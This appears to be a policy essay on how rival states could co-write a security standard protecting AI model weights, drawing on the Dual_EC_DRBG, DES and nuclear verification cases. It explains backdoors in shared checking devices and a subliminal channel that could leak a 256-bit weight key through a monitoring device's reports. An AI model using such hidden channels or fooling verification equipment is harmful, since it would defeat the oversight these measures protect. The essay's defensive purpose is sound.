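A joint standard would be hardest to weaken if any state could replace a part it distrusts with its own and still get its labs certified. It would also help if the states wrote the standard together, published their reasons, raised the minimum security levels over time, let both sides test it and had the right to withdraw suspect parts. These rules are inferences from the DES and Dual_EC_DRBG cases and from nuclear arms control, and rival states have not tried them together. They help least when an agency knows of an attack and won't explain it. States that trust each other as little as the United States and China do would probably do better with separate national standards that aim at the same results, and joint rules only for the few things they have to share.

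### Reasons, minimums and authors

Every requirement should come with a published reason. NIST published the Dual_EC point Q without one, so outsiders had no reasoning to check. If the drafters of a limit on outgoing data publish their estimate of how long a thief would need to copy the model weights, readers can ask whether the thief could shorten that time by compressing the file first.

Publishing the reasons for a rule also helps attackers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses this trade-off for a related problem, how states could check that rivals follow rules on large AI projects. Openness lets everyone test the checking methods, but it can also show a cheat how to fool them. The paper suggests publishing some details and keeping others secret. For a security standard, each requirement and its reason could be public while each lab keeps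 its floor plans and alarm settings secret.

The strongest objection to publishing reasons is that a state can publish a false one. An agency that wants a loose limit will find a respectable argument for it, just as a designer can find an innocent-looking procedure that generates a weak elliptic curve. Still, a published reason gives critics a claim to disprove.

The standard should set minimum security levels and no maximum, because the US export limits showed that a maximum can do damage for a long time. The minimums also need a review date, since the protection from a 56-bit key shrank every year. A review achieves little if disagreement among the states leaves a minimum unchanged, so the minimum could rise automatically. For example, the daily limit on outgoing data could halve every two years unless all the states voted to keep the current limit. A state that wanted a weak rule would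 then have to argue for it in public. However, laboratories would have to keep rebuilding their systems, sometimes for no good reason.

A minimum also tends to become the level everyone builds to, because a company that pays for more security gets the same certificate. Triple DES was available for years while most users stayed with 56-bit DES. If the standard sets no maximum, a state could keep inspectors out of its laboratories and call it extra security. The text would have to say that additional protection does not cancel any inspection the states have agreed to.

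No agency should write any part of the standard alone. The NSA supplied Dual_EC_DRBG to a NIST team that had no expert in elliptic curves, and the NSA designers of Simon and Speck edited the ISO project that was judging their ciphers. At least two delegations should draft each part of a joint standard, and the document should name who proposed each requirement. This would be slow, and a delegation without the right specialists might still sign something it didn't understand.

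Shared authorship also fails if both agencies want the same weakness, such as rules that stop criminals but not states. Their joint approval would then make the standard look balanced. The drafting group therefore needs members who would suffer from a weak standard, such as the laboratories and countries without a powerful interception agency. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that states and companies have often used international standards to advance their own interests, but still think the most influential standards bodies work well.

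### Letting each state use its own parts

The Dual_EC_DRBG standard let users choose their own points, but the testing rules took that choice away. A joint standard should describe what a component has to achieve and certify any cipher, random-number generator or constant that achieves it. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, gave the observed country a similar choice. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it could inspect the visitor's aircraft before the flight or supply one of its own.

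The freedom to use different designs would cause laboratories fewer problems than it would have caused banks, because laboratories have little need to exchange encrypted data with their rivals. Testers would have more work, since they would have to examine several designs instead of one.

A replacement constant can also be as suspect as the original, as Juniper's unexplained Q was. The certificate should therefore list every constant and how the state generated it, so that anyone who extracts a constant from a product can check it against the certificate.

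The freedom to choose becomes dangerous when one state's equipment sits inside another state's facility. *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (ScienceBlogs, 2018) describes a plan the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles without learning which of 1,000 silos held them. Each silo would contain a sealed unit with a sensor and an encryption module built by the Soviets. When the Soviets queried a unit, it would send "missile" or "no missile" with a code proving the message was genuine.

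Gus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, realised that the code could carry a second message. Suppose the module can produce two valid codes for the same answer, and sends one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. The Americans see a valid code either way, but the Soviets, who know how the module chooses, learn one hidden bit. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo out of 1,000. Simmons reports in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998) that popular digital signature schemes could by then hide a couple of hundred bits.

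The NSA had worked on the plan and thought the trick would be easy to prevent in practice. Some of the background is uncertain, because Simmons wrote it down about 20 years later and one reader of the blog thought he had confused two types of missile. The United States never used the system, and Simmons said this was because it cost too much. But the flaw he found is real, and it would apply to any device that reports from a rival's AI laboratory. A device with access to the 256-bit key that decrypts the weights could leak it in 26 reports by hiding ten bits in each. States should therefore be free to choose the cryptography in their own laboratories, but not in equipment that sends messages out of someone else's laboratory.

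### Sharing a device with a rival

Nuclear inspectors have studied the problem of shared equipment for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that a container holds a warhead, and the host wants to keep the warhead's design secret. The host fears that the measuring device will reveal too much, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it. Each side wants to be the last to examine it in private. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose the following procedure:

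1. The two sides design the device together. Neither may include a "black box", meaning any part that the other doesn't fully understand, and either can veto the design.
2. The host checks several identical copies in private.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home and dismantle.
4. Both sides test the chosen copy together and then use it.

The random choice makes cheating risky. Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector always recognises a rigged one when he takes it apart. If he dismantles only one, the host's best plan is to rig five, which gives it a 28% chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and dismantles an honest one. If he dismantles four, the host does best to rig two, and its chance of cheating undetected falls to 11%. Dismantling more copies hardly helps, because a host that rigs one of the ten always has a 10%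 chance that the inspector will use it. The two sides would have to build more copies to reduce the risk much further.

MacArthur and colleagues assume that both sides want the agreement to work, which may not be true of rivals in AI. They also acknowledge that experts don't yet understand well how random selection works in practice, and that guarding the copies between selection and inspection can be cumbersome and expensive. Joint design had been only partly tried when they wrote.

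Britain and Norway worked together from 2007 to develop a device that gives only a pass or a fail, according to the United Nations (2010). The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* explains that the team used cobalt-60 in place of weapons material so that everyone could discuss the design freely without the risk of spreading weapons secrets. States could do something similar for AI by testing joint equipment on a model whose weights are already public.

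*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips that would check compliance and report only the result, replacing a neutral inspector. Its enclosure would have to resist tampering by determined states. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state could hide a back door in jointly developed checking equipment and then pretend to comply. They recommend developing such equipment in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. Payment would have helped with Dual_EC_DRBG, because outsiders found the back door but had no strong incentive to keep pressing NIST about it.

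### Testing and withdrawal

Test laboratories from at least two sides should have to approve each component. One accredited laboratory certified Juniper's software on the basis of a generator that never ran, and a tester working for a rival state would have had more reason to look closely. Baker and colleagues also suggest running the same computation on devices from different suppliers and comparing the results. This would expose a back door that changes one supplier's results, unless the suppliers had coordinated.

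The drawback is that a vendor would have to show its designs to people who may work with a foreign intelligence agency, and their reports would list every weakness they found. Baker and colleagues point out that states may trust a third party more, but that an international body would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major state. One compromise they mention is a national office that hires citizens of other countries for part of the work.

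The strongest objection to rival testers is that they may find a flaw and keep it secret for their own agency to use. A neutral organisation could plant a few flaws in the test copies and see whether each tester reports them. That would expose a careless tester, but not one that reports ordinary flaws and hides a valuable one.

Any state should also be able to withdraw a component on suspicion alone, because a rule requiring proof would leave a well-made back door in place. NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG after 2007 because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, but outsiders had no way to produce such evidence.

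A state could misuse this right to hurt a rival's companies. It could also withdraw a strong component to push everyone onto a weaker one, much as the FREAK attackers made browsers fall back to short keys. Two limits would reduce the danger. The standard should name at least two approved options for every critical component, each meeting the same minimum, so that a withdrawal always leaves an adequate one. A withdrawal should take effect immediately in the laboratories of the state that asked for it, but elsewhere only if a second state agrees or nobody can explain the suspicious feature within, say, six months. Under these limits, the printed Q would have been removed in 2007, because nobody outside the NSA could explain it and the NSA would not.

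### A number that neither side controls

Two states will sometimes need a random value that neither has chosen, for example to generate a constant or to pick which of 100 security modules to dismantle. If one state draws the number, the other has to trust that the draw was fair. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) solves a simple version of this problem, in which a divorced couple living in different cities want to toss a coin for the car. The method below uses the same idea.

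Suppose the modules are numbered 0 to 99. State A secretly picks 37 and State B secretly picks 85. They do the following:

1. Each state commits to its number by hashing it and publishing the digest. Nobody can turn a digest back into the number, and neither state can find another number that gives the same digest.
2. When both digests are public, each state reveals its number, and the other checks it against the digest.
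3. They add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 100. Here 37 + 85 = 122, so the result is 22, and they dismantle module 22.

The result is unpredictable even if only one of the states chose at random. Suppose A picked 37 dishonestly but B drew its number fairly. If B drew 0, the result is 37. If B drew 1, it is 38, and so on up to 62, which gives 99. The results then start again at 0, so 63 gives 0 and 99 gives 36. B's 100 numbers are equally likely and each gives a different result, so every module has exactly a one in 100 chance of being chosen. A would have the same guarantee if B were the dishonest one.

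This works only if neither state knows the other's number when it chooses. If A announced 37 first and B wanted module 50, B would choose 13, because 37 + 13 = 50. The commitments prevent this by fixing both numbers before either becomes public.

With only 100 possible numbers, B could hash all of them and see which one matches A's digest. Each state therefore adds a long random string to its number before hashing and reveals the string along with the number. B could also copy A's digest, wait for A to reveal 37 and its string, and then reveal the same. The result would be 74. Copying would always give an even number, so B could prevent anyone from ever dismantling an odd-numbered module. If each state includes its own name in the text it hashes, a copied digest will fail the check.

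The method doesn't stop a state from refusing to reveal its number. Suppose A reveals first. B can then work out that the result will be 22, and if it has rigged module 22, it may claim to have lost its number. If the states then start again, B gets another draw. A state that wants any one of ten modules chosen has a 10% chance in a single draw, but 19% if it can refuse once.

Blum also saw that a person who disliked the result might claim that the other's message had never arrived. He proposed that both sides sign their messages so that a judge could force them to finish, but no judge can force a state to do so. Mathematicians have proved that if the honest side must still end up with a result, no exchange of messages between two parties can fully remove the advantage of quitting early, although more rounds can reduce it.

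The states would need an agreed penalty instead. For example, if B refuses, A could choose which modules to dismantle and how many. Refusing would help B much less if the states were choosing a constant. Suppose B secretly knows how to break one constant in a million. Each refusal is public and gives B only one more try, so even after ten refusals its chance of getting a constant it can break would be about 1 in 90,000. A designer who generates constants in private can try a million of them without anyone noticing.

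The two states must also agree beforehand how to turn the number into a constant. For Q, they would hash the number to a point on the curve, as in the procedure with a published phrase. If they instead multiplied P by the number, everyone would know the number that links the two points, and anyone could use the back door.

The method doesn't protect anyone else if the two states work together to choose the result. Other countries, universities or laboratories can fix this by contributing their own numbers, because the result is random as long as at least one participant is honest.

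### When an agency won't explain

A shared random number helps when any random value will do. The DES S-boxes needed carefully chosen values, and the reasons for them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis. Suppose an agency on one side of a joint AI standard knows of a similar secret attack. It can protect every laboratory by asking for a change, but only if the others accept the change without an explanation. They have three options:

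| Response | If the change is honest | If it hides a weakness | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it | Laboratories are safe from the attack at once | Every laboratory adopts the weakness | The DES S-boxes (honest), the points in Dual_EC_DRBG (very probably not) |
| Reject it | Laboratories stay exposed to an attack that the agency knows | Nobody is harmed | ISO's rejection of Simon and Speck |
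| Accept it and demand an explanation by a fixed date | Laboratories are safe at once, and the agency later gives up its secret | Laboratories are exposed until the date | IBM's publication of the S-box criteria in 1994, which nobody had required |

Accepting unexplained changes was right for the S-boxes and wrong for Dual_EC_DRBG, though the NSA gave outsiders much the same reason to trust it in both cases. A rival state would have even less reason to trust such changes. Rejecting unexplained changes is safer when good alternatives exist, as they did for Simon and Speck. Rejecting the S-box changes would have harmed DES, because Biham and Shamir found the cipher very easy to break with random S-boxes.

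Requiring the agency to explain its change by a fixed date looks like the best compromise. To strengthen this rule, the agency would write its full explanation when it proposes the change and publish a cryptographic hash of it, so that it couldn't substitute a different explanation later. If it missed the date or the explanation proved inadequate, the change would automatically lapse. The date would have to be early. DES users waited 17 years for the S-box criteria, and a hidden weakness could do most of its damage in that time.

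But an agency faced with a disclosure rule may prefer to say nothing. If NBS had required disclosure after five years, the NSA might well have kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis and left IBM to find the problem for itself. A strict rule can therefore deprive the laboratories of an improvement without anyone outside the agency knowing.

Whether a state must explain a change it proposes should depend on the kind of change. Other states can accept a new restriction without explanation if they can meet it with their own equipment. If one delegation asks for thicker shielding around the servers, the other can buy the shielding from its own suppliers, and at worst it wastes money. States should reject unexplained constants and devices that only one side can make. For cases in between, such as a new setting in equipment that both sides build, the proposing state would have to disclose its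 reasons by a set date.

Another option is to limit the agency's choice. The states could use their shared random numbers to generate 1,000 candidates, and the agency could strike out the ones it considers weak without saying why. If a weakness known only to the agency occurs in one candidate in a million, there is only a 0.1% chance that any candidate on the list has it. This works only if good candidates are common, so it wouldn't have worked for DES, because good S-boxes are rare.

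Sometimes an agency can explain a protection without revealing anything valuable. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive weapons information. The Soviets could build their own locks, so they didn't have to trust an American device.

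### One standard or two?

States can avoid much of this risk by not writing a joint standard. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which states work on something together, from coordination, in which they agree on a goal and pursue it separately. They think shared protocols suit coordination well, especially if the states agree on results instead of methods. For example, the United States and China might agree that no criminal group should be able to copy a leading model's weights, even with an employee's help, and each would then write its own rules to achieve that.

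Under this arrangement, neither side could plant anything in the other's equipment. An agency that knew of a secret attack could also strengthen its own country's standard without needing a rival's trust. Bucknall and colleagues see a precedent in ISO's work on cryptographic standards, where countries developed frameworks together but kept their own secure implementations.

The main objection is that results are harder to check than methods. An inspector can see whether a server room has two locks, but not whether a criminal group could get past them. A state might claim to have met the goal while its laboratories stayed careless, and if terrorists stole a model from one, a rival state would suffer too. With a common text, the rival could at least point to the broken rule.

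Better checking methods would help, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the vast majority of the approaches it covers need years of research before they are ready. It lists protecting model weights against theft among the tasks that have to start early.

Separate standards also don't protect laboratories from their own government's intelligence agency. Dual_EC_DRBG, for example, was in a US standard. The rules on published reasons, named authors and replaceable parts would matter just as much inside each country. Smaller countries would probably adopt one of the two standards, along with any weakness its writers had left in it.

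Separate standards still look like the better choice for Washington and Beijing for now. A joint standard depends on procedures like those of MacArthur and colleagues, which assume that both sides want the agreement to succeed. The two governments would still need to share a few things, including the list of agreed results, a format for reporting thefts and any device that inspectors bring into a laboratory. Of these, the device is the one that would be worth designing jointly, and they could develop it on a published model without either side risking its own weights.
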